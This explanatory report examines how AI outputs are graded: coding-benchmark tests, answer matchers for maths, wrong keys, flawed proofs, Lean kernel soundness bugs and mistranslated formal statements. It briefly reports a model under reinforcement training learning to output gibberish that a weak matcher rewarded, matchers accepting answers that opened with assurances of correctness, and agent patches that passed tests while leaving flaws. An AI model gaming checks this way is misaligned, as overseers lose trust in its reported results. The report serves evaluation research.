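An unstated requirement is something the project expects but the task description doesn't mention. One task in METR's 2025 comparison was to add a `forEach` function to stdlib-js. It calls a given function once for each element in a collection. The developers' tests use it to add up the numbers from 1 to 4 in several kinds of collection, and check that the total is 10. METR's reviewer found no fault in the core functionality of the model's version, but it behaved differently from the developers' version in two ways that the tests don't cover.

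| Behaviour | Developers' version | Model's version | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Value returned at the end | Nothing (`undefined`) | The original collection | No |
| Empty position in some array-like objects | Calls the second function | Skips the position | No |

Both versions hand ordinary arrays to JavaScript's built-in `forEach`, which skips empty positions, so the last difference affects only collections that lack this function. The reviewer couldn't tell from the task description which behaviour was right in either case. A test could easily require the developers' behaviour, but it would then reject a version that does everything the description asks. Someone with authority over the project has to decide what the function should do before a test can enforce it. The reviewer still judged that the patch's tests, documentation and formatting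 needed about 30 minutes of work.

A developer who knows a project well can write tests for requirements that follow from how the rest of the project works. In a Hypothesis task, users wanted the library to generate example values for a type that they had given a new name. The model's patch made the library look up the original type. Hypothesis also lets users register their own rules for generating values, and the patch ignored any rule registered for the new name. The bug report didn't mention such rules, but the developers' tests covered them, so the patch failed.

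Breakage in other parts of the code is the easiest kind of problem to catch automatically, at least when those parts already have tests. SWE-bench reruns existing tests to catch it, which may explain why METR's maintainers seldom cited it. Ritter suggests that where they did, the projects may not have had enough tests, and that a maintainer who knows the whole codebase can spot such breakage.

New tests written for a particular change can catch some of what existing tests miss. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write tests that pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. Such a failure shows that the behaviour has changed, sometimes in ways the engineers had overlooked, but the programmer may have wanted the new behaviour. The researchers therefore asked engineers, who knew what the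 code change was for, whether the new behaviour was intended. Of 41 reports, engineers immediately confirmed 8 as real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. Most of the reports were false alarms, but engineers said they could dismiss one in a few minutes.

Whether a test can catch a security weakness depends on the type of weakness. A test can send a malicious request and check that the attack fails. A signing key written into the code is harder to test for, because the program behaves correctly until somebody reads the key. A scanner is better suited to finding it, though a person still has to sort the real problems from the false alarms. In the study by Bai and colleagues, nearly a third of the flagged patches were false alarms.

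Fixes that treat only a symptom are harder to catch with tests, because they may block the first example a tester would try. Bai and colleagues describe a program that built a system command from outside input, which let an attacker add their own command. The agent's patch limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the available tests, which used only harmless inputs. A test with a short malicious input would have exposed the flaw.

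Another agent tried to restrict a program to files in a permitted folder, but it compared file locations as plain text. Suppose the permitted folder is `/srv/public` and the program accepts any location that begins with those characters. It would refuse `/etc/passwords`, so an obvious test would pass, but it would also accept `/srv/public-old/passwords`. A test could catch this if its author thought of a neighbouring folder with a similar name. A reviewer who knows not to compare file locations as plain text can reject the patch without finding an input that breaks it.

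Some of what maintainers know can be written down in advance. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that combines hidden tests with a marking scheme written by maintainers. The scheme covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. A patch fails if it violates any criterion that would lead a maintainer to refuse to merge it. Cognition claims in *Introducing FrontierCode* that its benchmark has an 81% lower rate of wrong acceptances than SWE-bench Pro. Each task took about 40 hours of work.

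## How reliable is comparing a mathematical answer with a key?

Grading a mathematics problem with a definite final answer seems to need far less preparation than grading a coding task. Nobody has to write tests or a marking scheme, because a program, called a matcher, only has to decide whether two answers are the same. But the matcher may misjudge whether the answers are equal, the answer key may be wrong, or a solution may reach the right answer through invalid reasoning.

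### How a program compares two answers

The procedure usually has three steps:

1. The program extracts the final answer from the solution. The prompt typically tells the model to put this answer in a box, so the program can find the box and ignore everything else.
2. It normalises the answer by removing spaces and formatting and rewriting common variants in one form.
3. It tests whether the result equals the key by comparing the two character by character, by using computer algebra, or by asking a language model.

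Suppose a problem asks at how many points the diagonals of a convex polygon with n corners cross, if no three cross at the same point. Any four corners determine exactly one crossing, so the answer is the number of ways to choose four corners out of n. The key gives this as C(n, 4), and a model submits n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two formulas are equal (both give 15 for a hexagon), but a character-by-character comparison rejects the model's answer. A computer algebra program can confirm that they are equal by expanding the first formula, subtracting the second and getting zero, provided that it can parse the notation in the key.

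*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule-based matcher rejected this answer. It also rejected 45° where the key was π/4, which is the same angle. A program that compares only the values finds that 45 does not equal roughly 0.785. A language model can recognise that both are angles and convert one to the other.

Computer algebra also has a theoretical limit. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas are equal for every value of their variable, even if they use only arithmetic, a few constants, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Most benchmark answers are much simpler than the formulas in his proof, so failures in practice come mainly from notation, units and context.

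FrontierMath avoids some of these failures by controlling the form of the answer. According to Epoch AI, the prompt specifies the type of Python object to return, often an integer or a formula in a computer algebra library. This removes the need to find the answer in a page of text.

### How often does the matcher err?

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based matchers on four sets of mathematics problems and one set of general science problems. One matcher, Verl, mostly compares characters, while the other two also interpret mathematical notation. The researchers had GPT-4o decide whether each answer was equivalent to the key. For one of the stronger models in the study, the table shows the share of correct answers that each matcher rejected.

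| Collection | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

On the four mathematics collections, interpreting the notation cut the average rate of wrong rejections from 14% to 7% or 8%. Wrong rejections were more common on harder problems and for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A matcher that works well on school exercises may therefore underestimate the strongest models the most.

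According to GPT-4o's labels, about 1% or less of the mathematical answers that the matchers accepted were wrong. Two people who labelled 1,000 examples agreed closely with GPT-4o, but their kappa of 0.93 still implies disagreement on roughly 2% or 3% of examples. An error rate as low as 1% could therefore consist largely of labelling mistakes. The labels also show only whether an answer matches the key, so the study can't detect wrong keys.

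Having a language model reconsider the answers that the rules reject can reduce wrong rejections. Huang and colleagues got the best results with a small model that other researchers had trained for this purpose. Adding it to the Hugging Face matcher reduced the average rate of wrong rejections on the mathematics collections from about 7% to 1%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose only from about 0.5% to 0.9%.

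The same small model made mistakes that a human marker almost never would. When Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 problems with various kinds of nonsense, it accepted 18% of the gibberish and 22% of the answers that opened with a phrase such as an assurance that the answer was correct. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted meaningless symbols, such as a single bracket, 44% of the time. Larger models usually did better. A model trained to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of nonsense.

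These weaknesses matter little when the solutions are genuine attempts to solve the problem, because those are rarely just a single bracket, but they matter much more in training. When Huang and colleagues used one fine-tuned matcher to reward a model, the model began to output single symbols and gibberish after about 450 training steps.

Rules remain the safer choice where they accept nearly all correct answers, but they work less well for some types of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with rule-based and model-based matchers and finds that a strong model-based matcher is especially important when answers are hard to verify.

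### Two judges on olympiad problems

Model-based matchers also make mistakes on honest answers, particularly when the mathematics is hard. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician reviewed all the problem statements, edited 647 and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for comparison with a key. Five language models answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and two other models judged the answers: Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's creators had trained for the purpose, and the newer GPT-5 mini.

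The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and attributed 14 to errors in the benchmark. Excluding those, they found Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of cases, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent.

That figure covers only disagreements, and the two judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 280 of the 4,181 answers (7%), plus any answers on which both judges were wrong.

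GPT-5's total score was nearly the same whether Omni-Judge or GPT-5 mini was the judge, so Omni-Judge must have wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected similar numbers of GPT-5's answers. Its errors did not cancel out for every model. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge, and one model's score on the hardest quarter of the problems differed by 12 percentage points between the judges.

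One disagreement shows how difficult the comparison can be. The key gave the answer as a sum,

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1),

where "min" means the smaller of two numbers. GPT-5 submitted n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. Omni-Judge rejected this because the formulas had different structures, while GPT-5 mini accepted it. The mathematicians confirmed that the two were equal, with help from a panel of five language models.

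Testing only a few values could have missed a wrong answer. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sum is 1, 2, 4 and 7. The formula 1 + n(n − 1)/2 gives the same four values, so a matcher that tried only those would wrongly accept it. At n = 5, the formula gives 11, but the correct value is 10.

### When the key or the problem is wrong

Even a perfect matcher gives the wrong verdict if the key is wrong. Of the 14 benchmark errors that Ballon and colleagues found among the 100 disagreements, 11 were wrong or incomplete keys. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 9² + 2² is 85, which is 5 × 17.

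GPT-5 correctly gave the solutions as all pairs for which m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). GPT-5 mini rejected this answer because its instructions were to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons. A human marker with the same instructions might also have rejected it, but one free to question the key could have found the key's mistake by trying one more pair.

Other problems were unsuitable for grading against a key. The original statements of 61 problems included an image. For 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. Another 54 problems asked for an estimate and awarded points according to its accuracy. One of GPT-5's estimates should have received 18.44 out of 20 points under the problem's scoring rule, but the judge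 marked it wrong because it did not equal the exact value.

### The FrontierMath corrections

FrontierMath contains errors even though experts wrote and vetted its problems rather than collecting them from contest websites. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI recalls its original estimate that 7% of the problems were erroneous, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or checking script. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it used 10% as a cautious estimate.

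The true error rate was much higher. In an update dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. Version 2, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Its changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. The rate was similar across difficulty levels, with changes to 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%).

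The 42% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7%, because the corrections may include less serious errors. The May figure is a fairer comparison. Even if only half of those flags were valid, about a sixth of the problems would have fatal errors, more than twice the original estimate.

This mistake also affected conclusions about AI systems. In its October article, Epoch estimated that existing models would solve no more than 70% of the problems in the first three tiers, even with many attempts. It attributed 10 percentage points of the remaining 30% to errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond those models. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account for the whole 30%.

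Wrong keys on FrontierMath mostly cause correct answers to be rejected. The answers are typically large integers or complicated formulas, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by luck, though it could match one by making the same mistake as the problem's author. Correcting the keys should therefore raise scores, and backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says version 2 shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Part of any increase over older published scores comes from the corrections, so measuring progress requires running old and new models on the same version.

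The case is strong evidence that difficult problems can still contain many errors after experts write and vet them, and that the people responsible can badly underestimate how many remain. It is much weaker evidence about how well AI would review such problems alone. In its notices, Epoch doesn't explain how reviewers confirmed individual flags, or report how many flags they dismissed or how many errors the AI-assisted review missed. No separate group of mathematicians rechecked the problems for the same amount of time without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again rather than from the AI.

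### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Even with a correct key and a perfect matcher, a matching answer doesn't establish that the solution is sound. Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible value of xy, where x and y are non-negative numbers that add up to 2. A solver argues that, because the problem treats x and y alike, the maximum must occur when they are equal. This gives 1, which is correct, but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the maximum occurs there.

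But the argument is invalid. Applied to the largest value of x² + y², the same reasoning gives 2, which is the smallest value. The largest is 4, when one number is 0 and the other is 2. A sound solution to the original problem could use the identity xy = 1 − (x − 1)², which shows that xy never exceeds 1, but an answer checker gives both solutions full marks.

Research on AI-written proofs suggests that some models often reach a correct final answer through a flawed argument. In early 2025, Petrov and colleagues found significant flaws in models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but those problems require proofs, so the results don't show how often a correct final answer comes with a bad argument. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues measured this directly in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), using 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that normally grades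 only final answers. They kept solutions with correct final answers and had people grade the full arguments. The corpus's 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's result by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The published figures imply that between 30% and 40% of o3's correct answers came with an invalid proof, depending on how one reads them. Anyone who compared the two models' reasoning by final answers alone would have missed a large difference.

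Some of these failures could be mistakes by the graders. In the corpus as a whole, two people graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If all the graders are equally accurate and err independently, that level of agreement implies an error rate of about 5%. At that rate, they would fail about 5% of Gemini's proofs even if every one were valid, so grading errors could explain most of Gemini's 8% drop but only a small part of o3's. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may have a smaller gap.

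Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from across the corpus. Only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

Making the answer hard to guess only partly prevents a model from reaching it without a proof. A model with access to Python could calculate the sum from the Omni-MATH problem for n from 1 to 20, find that rounding up n(n + 1)/3 gives the right value each time, and submit that formula without proving that it holds for larger n. The formula would almost certainly be correct, and a matcher should accept it if the question asks only for a formula.

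## How far can a machine-checked proof be trusted?

A proof assistant such as Lean checks the argument itself, which an answer key cannot do, and it applies the same checks to a proof of one line or a million.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Many programming languages give every piece of data a type, such as number or text, and refuse to run a program that mixes them up. Lean extends the idea to mathematics. A proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a piece of data, called a term, that has that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the proposition. Here is a complete example:

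```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" yields a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof, which the kernel checks from the inside out:

1. The first line gives h the type p ∧ q.
2. By the definition of "and", `h.right` has the type q and `h.left` has the type p.
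3. `And.intro` takes a proof of any proposition a and a proof of any proposition b, and returns a proof of a ∧ b. Here it returns a term of type q ∧ p.
4. The first line asks for a term of that type, so the kernel accepts the proof.

With `h.left` and `h.right` the other way round, the term would have the type p ∧ q, and Lean would reject it.

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function whose parameters are the hypotheses and whose body is the proof. A proof that something holds for every number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the core of Lean's logic as 13 rules, which determine what type a term has and when two terms count as equal. Newly defined types add equations to these. The kernel also has to calculate, because 2 + 2 and 4 are different expressions for the same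 number, and a proof about one should also count as a proof about the other.

None of these steps depends on where the term came from. Lean users rarely write terms by hand. They call programs known as tactics, which search for a suitable term, or have a language model write the code. If the search goes wrong, the result doesn't have the required type. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes an older design, called LCF, in which any program may look for a proof but can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions. Both designs allow an unreliable search because a small, separate part of the system determines what is accepted as a theorem.

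### What users still have to trust

| Component | What could go wrong | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The rules themselves might allow a contradiction | A proof that they are consistent if standard set theory is |
| Kernel | The program might apply the rules wrongly | A second, separately written checker |
| Axioms | An extra assumption might be false | A printed list of the axioms a theorem uses |
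| Compiler | It might turn correct kernel code into a faulty program | A checker in another programming language |
| Hardware | A memory error might change a result | A repeat run on another machine |
| Build | Code supplied with the proof might interfere with the check | An exported copy of the proof, checked elsewhere |

Users must also trust that the formal statement means what its author intended.

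The logic is probably the safest part to trust. Carneiro proved that the logic of Lean 3, the previous version, is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. The current version, Lean 4, has extra features that this proof doesn't directly cover.

The axioms behind a Lean proof are easy to inspect, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and an unfinished step anywhere in the proof appears on the list as an additional one. So does any calculation that Lean runs as compiled code for speed, because the proof is then only as reliable as the compiler. Separate checkers can't verify such a calculation.

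The build matters most when the author is unknown, because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the proof. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For honest work, the guide says the check marks beside a theorem in the editor are sufficient in everyday use. For the riskiest cases, it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in isolation. The kernel then checks an exported copy of the proof against a statement the user wrote separately.

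Lean's check marks can be wrong even when its kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying them beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was in a text-handling function outside the kernel and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security company found it while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

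### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees, who worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the theoretical part in 2005.

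Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof. In 2010, he and five colleagues published a revision that lists errors in the original proof, which they repaired. The team completed the formal proof in August 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors described it in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). Verifying one part of the proof, a long list of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours.

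The team had to divide the work between two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. In HOL Light, they proved that the conjecture follows from a classification of certain graphs, which they had proved in Isabelle, and from the inequalities, which they had checked separately on many computers. A person still had to confirm that the classification meant the same thing in both systems. This check was much smaller than the one that had exhausted the referees, but the formal proof had taken 11 years.

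### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, first stated in 1859, is that every input at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, is a complex number with real part 1/2. The proof is the 17 million lines of Lean that accompany Alpöge's four-page note. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the archive contains about 175,000 files.

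A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools first confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. According to Mint (2026), the organisations then ran several checkers on an exported copy, so that no program hidden in the original files could interfere. The checkers included Lean's official kernel, third-party checkers written in different programming languages, and con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

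Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This omits two other possibilities, a contradiction in Lean's logic and a mistake in the formal statement. A mistake in the statement is less of a worry here than usual, because Alpöge did not write the statement he proved. It comes from an earlier project, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The organisations certified only the proof of the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version.

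Ordinary review has barely begun. In December, International Business Times reported that the Fields medalist James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Mathematicians were also still reading a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had begun sharing his work months earlier.

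A week before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman raised a general objection to such certificates in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority because he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. His objection is about what a reader knows and has little bearing on how often the checker errs. It applies equally to the many published theorems that mathematicians use because a referee approved them.

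A certificate also can't replace a referee's judgment of whether a result is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who advises the Lean organisation, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35.

### When kernels fail

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro writes that nobody ever reported one in Lean 3's kernel. New features made Lean 4's kernel faster but also introduced some soundness bugs. Seven came to light in another proof assistant, Rocq, in March 2026, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle has also had some.

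The best-known Lean case involves the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Lean's kernel was missing a check on one kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

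skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The developers wrote a fix within an hour. The Lean (2026) release notes show that a corrected version came out the same day. The public record therefore gives three days from the false proof to the report and less than one from the report to the repair. The bug itself may have been there for years, since it was in a part of the kernel that Carneiro lists among the additions to Lean 4.

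A week earlier, Lean (2026) had announced a fix for another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean (2026) release of 10 August included both fixes and repaired three more soundness bugs. Only two of these five bugs affected people who used comparator. The release of 21 August fixed two further soundness bugs in the kernel, as well as a memory fault in the software on which the kernel runs, which could also lead to a false proof. According to Lean (2026), it also replaced an outdated arithmetic library that sometimes gave wrong results. Not counting the library, Lean fixed eight faults in a month.

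Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who reported one of the August bugs, worked with language models, as did Hulin and Kumar. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. If so, the bugs were found close together because people were searching harder, not because the kernel had suddenly become worse, and the long quiet period beforehand was weaker evidence of soundness than it seemed.

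Most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true, so a disproof was bound to attract suspicion, but a false proof of a plausible statement might not.

### How much does a second checker add?

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of a kernel is unlikely to appear in another. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the general form of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs.

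The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But 1,255 inputs made more than one program fail, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made equivalent mistakes on those parts.

A second program still helped. The published counts imply that two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for one program alone. Joint failures were therefore about 50 times rarer than failures of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, joint failures would have been roughly 2,000 times rarer.

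Lean's recent bugs allow a similar comparison on a very small scale. The table covers two other checkers: nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean.

| Fault in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check (the Collatz case) | Did not have this fault, but a week-old version accepted the disproof because of another | Had the same fault |
| Failure to recognise some malformed terms | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
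| Comparisons that depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Memory fault in the underlying software | Unaffected | Not reported |

lean4lean had the Collatz fault because Carneiro had adapted the relevant part from the official kernel, so the two were not independent there. nanoda's failure in that case is more troubling, because its fault had nothing to do with Lean's. Knight and Leveson's inputs were random, so two programs failed together only if the same input happened to expose a fault in both. Someone who constructs a proof can combine separate faults on purpose. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug, which its developers had fixed about a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's. A second checker therefore helps much less if users don't keep it up to date.

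The Lean Kernel Arena, Lean's public comparison of proof checkers, provides a larger sample. In late November 2026, it covered 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, much as Knight and Leveson would have predicted. Some of the checkers are variants of each other, which explains part of the overlap. The tests are public, so developers can correct their checkers until they pass, which makes the perfect scores less impressive.

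### Checkers with proofs of their own

Another way to reduce the risk is to prove that a checker follows the rules. Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean in Lean partly for this purpose, because one can state and prove facts about Lean programs in Lean itself. He defined the logic formally and began proving that each part of the checker follows it. The proof was incomplete when he described it, but the work had already exposed one soundness bug.

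con-leche and con-ron go further. According to Mint, formal proofs establish that neither can accept an incorrect proof. Such a guarantee covers every possible input, so it also covers deliberately constructed proofs, including ones that exploit faults nobody has thought of. Users no longer have to trust all of the checker's code. They have to trust the much shorter definition of the logic, and the compiler and hardware that run the checker.

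They also have to trust whatever checked the guarantee. If that was Lean's own kernel, the circularity is a limited worry, because the kernel's known faults involve contrived definitions that an honest proof about a checker would be very unlikely to contain by accident, and several other checkers can examine the same proof. Such a guarantee can't show that the logic is free of contradiction without assuming something stronger, a limit that Kurt Gödel established in 1931.

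The guarantee also covers only wrong acceptances, not failures to accept valid proofs. In the Arena, con-leche gave no verdict on nine of the 247 tests that have a definite right answer, and six of those nine were valid proofs.

### Kernels and referees compared

No study has given the same proofs to a kernel and to referees and then established which verdicts were right. The available figures also describe different things, since the kernel bugs are known ways to deceive a checker, while the evidence on referees concerns honest mistakes in papers.

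For proofs written in good faith, the best evidence is Mathlib, whose contributors wanted to formalise mathematics and had no reason to get invalid proofs past the kernel. Of the Arena's 36 checkers, 25 accepted the whole library, including con-leche and con-ron. Nine did not finish or declined the test. The other two rejected it, but both had accepted invalid proofs elsewhere. If the official kernel had wrongly accepted anything in Mathlib, two dozen other checkers would have had to make the same mistake. There seems to be no recorded case of mathematicians having to withdraw an ordinary Lean theorem because of a kernel bug. Journals have no comparable record, because experts keep finding errors in published papers.

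Three recent retractions are too few to show whether papers with Lean code are more reliable than papers without it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and that the three papers retracted so far all came without it. If every paper had been equally likely to be retracted, the chance that all three would lack Lean code would still be about 17% (0.55³). Xena attributes the retractions to a sign error, so all three may stem from a single mistake.

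Machine checking has less of an advantage over human review when the author may be trying to get a false proof accepted, or has used a system that searches for anything the checker will accept. Eight faults in a month suggest some caution about relying on a single kernel to check a proof of unknown origin. Acceptance by several up-to-date checkers, at least one of them formally verified, is much stronger evidence.

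Errors are also easier to correct once found. After a kernel repair, anyone can run old proofs through the new version, and the official checker needs about half an hour of processor time for all of Mathlib. A journal that learned its referees tend to miss a certain kind of mistake could not ask them to reread every past paper. The largest proofs, however, need more than an ordinary computer to recheck. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

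## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, and somebody has to write that statement. Xena gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

The theorem in the code is that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the theorem as written is false. Fermat meant positive numbers, and adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 would fix the statement.

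Lean accepts this definition because it is well-formed, even though the claim it states is false. The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the claim, so a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof of this one. But it would accept a valid proof of the negation, and someone who overlooked the zeros might then conclude that the proof refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

A false formal statement mostly wastes effort, because nobody can prove it. A statement weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it looks like a proof of the intended claim. A proof of a stronger statement still establishes the intended claim.

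### Common faults

Zero can also make a theorem too easy. One problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, concerns a sequence in which the terms a_d, for all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The original problem assumes this sum for every positive n, but the Lean version also assumes it for n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies the assumption, so the theorem holds vacuously and a model could prove it without any number theory.

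Other faults occur because Lean assigns values to some expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. In Lean, any number divided by zero is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Another FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5, usual subtraction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
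| b² − 4b + 5, Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so the usual N contains 1 and every element of M. In the Lean version, N lacks both 1 and 2, so M contains N instead. The formal statement that M is contained in N is therefore false.

The same convention can expose a missing condition. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) estimate an unknown quantity θ by dividing a measurement y = φθ by φ. Lean won't accept a proof that the estimate equals θ unless the theorem assumes that φ isn't zero. Without that assumption, the estimate could be 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0 whatever θ is.

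A translator may drop a condition. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad asks for a proof that the midpoints of all pairs of 997 points in a plane include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct, so they could all coincide and have only one midpoint.

A translator may also drop part of the conclusion. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and for the cases in which equality holds. Some Lean versions contain only the inequality. A proof of such a version is valid but would lose marks in the competition.

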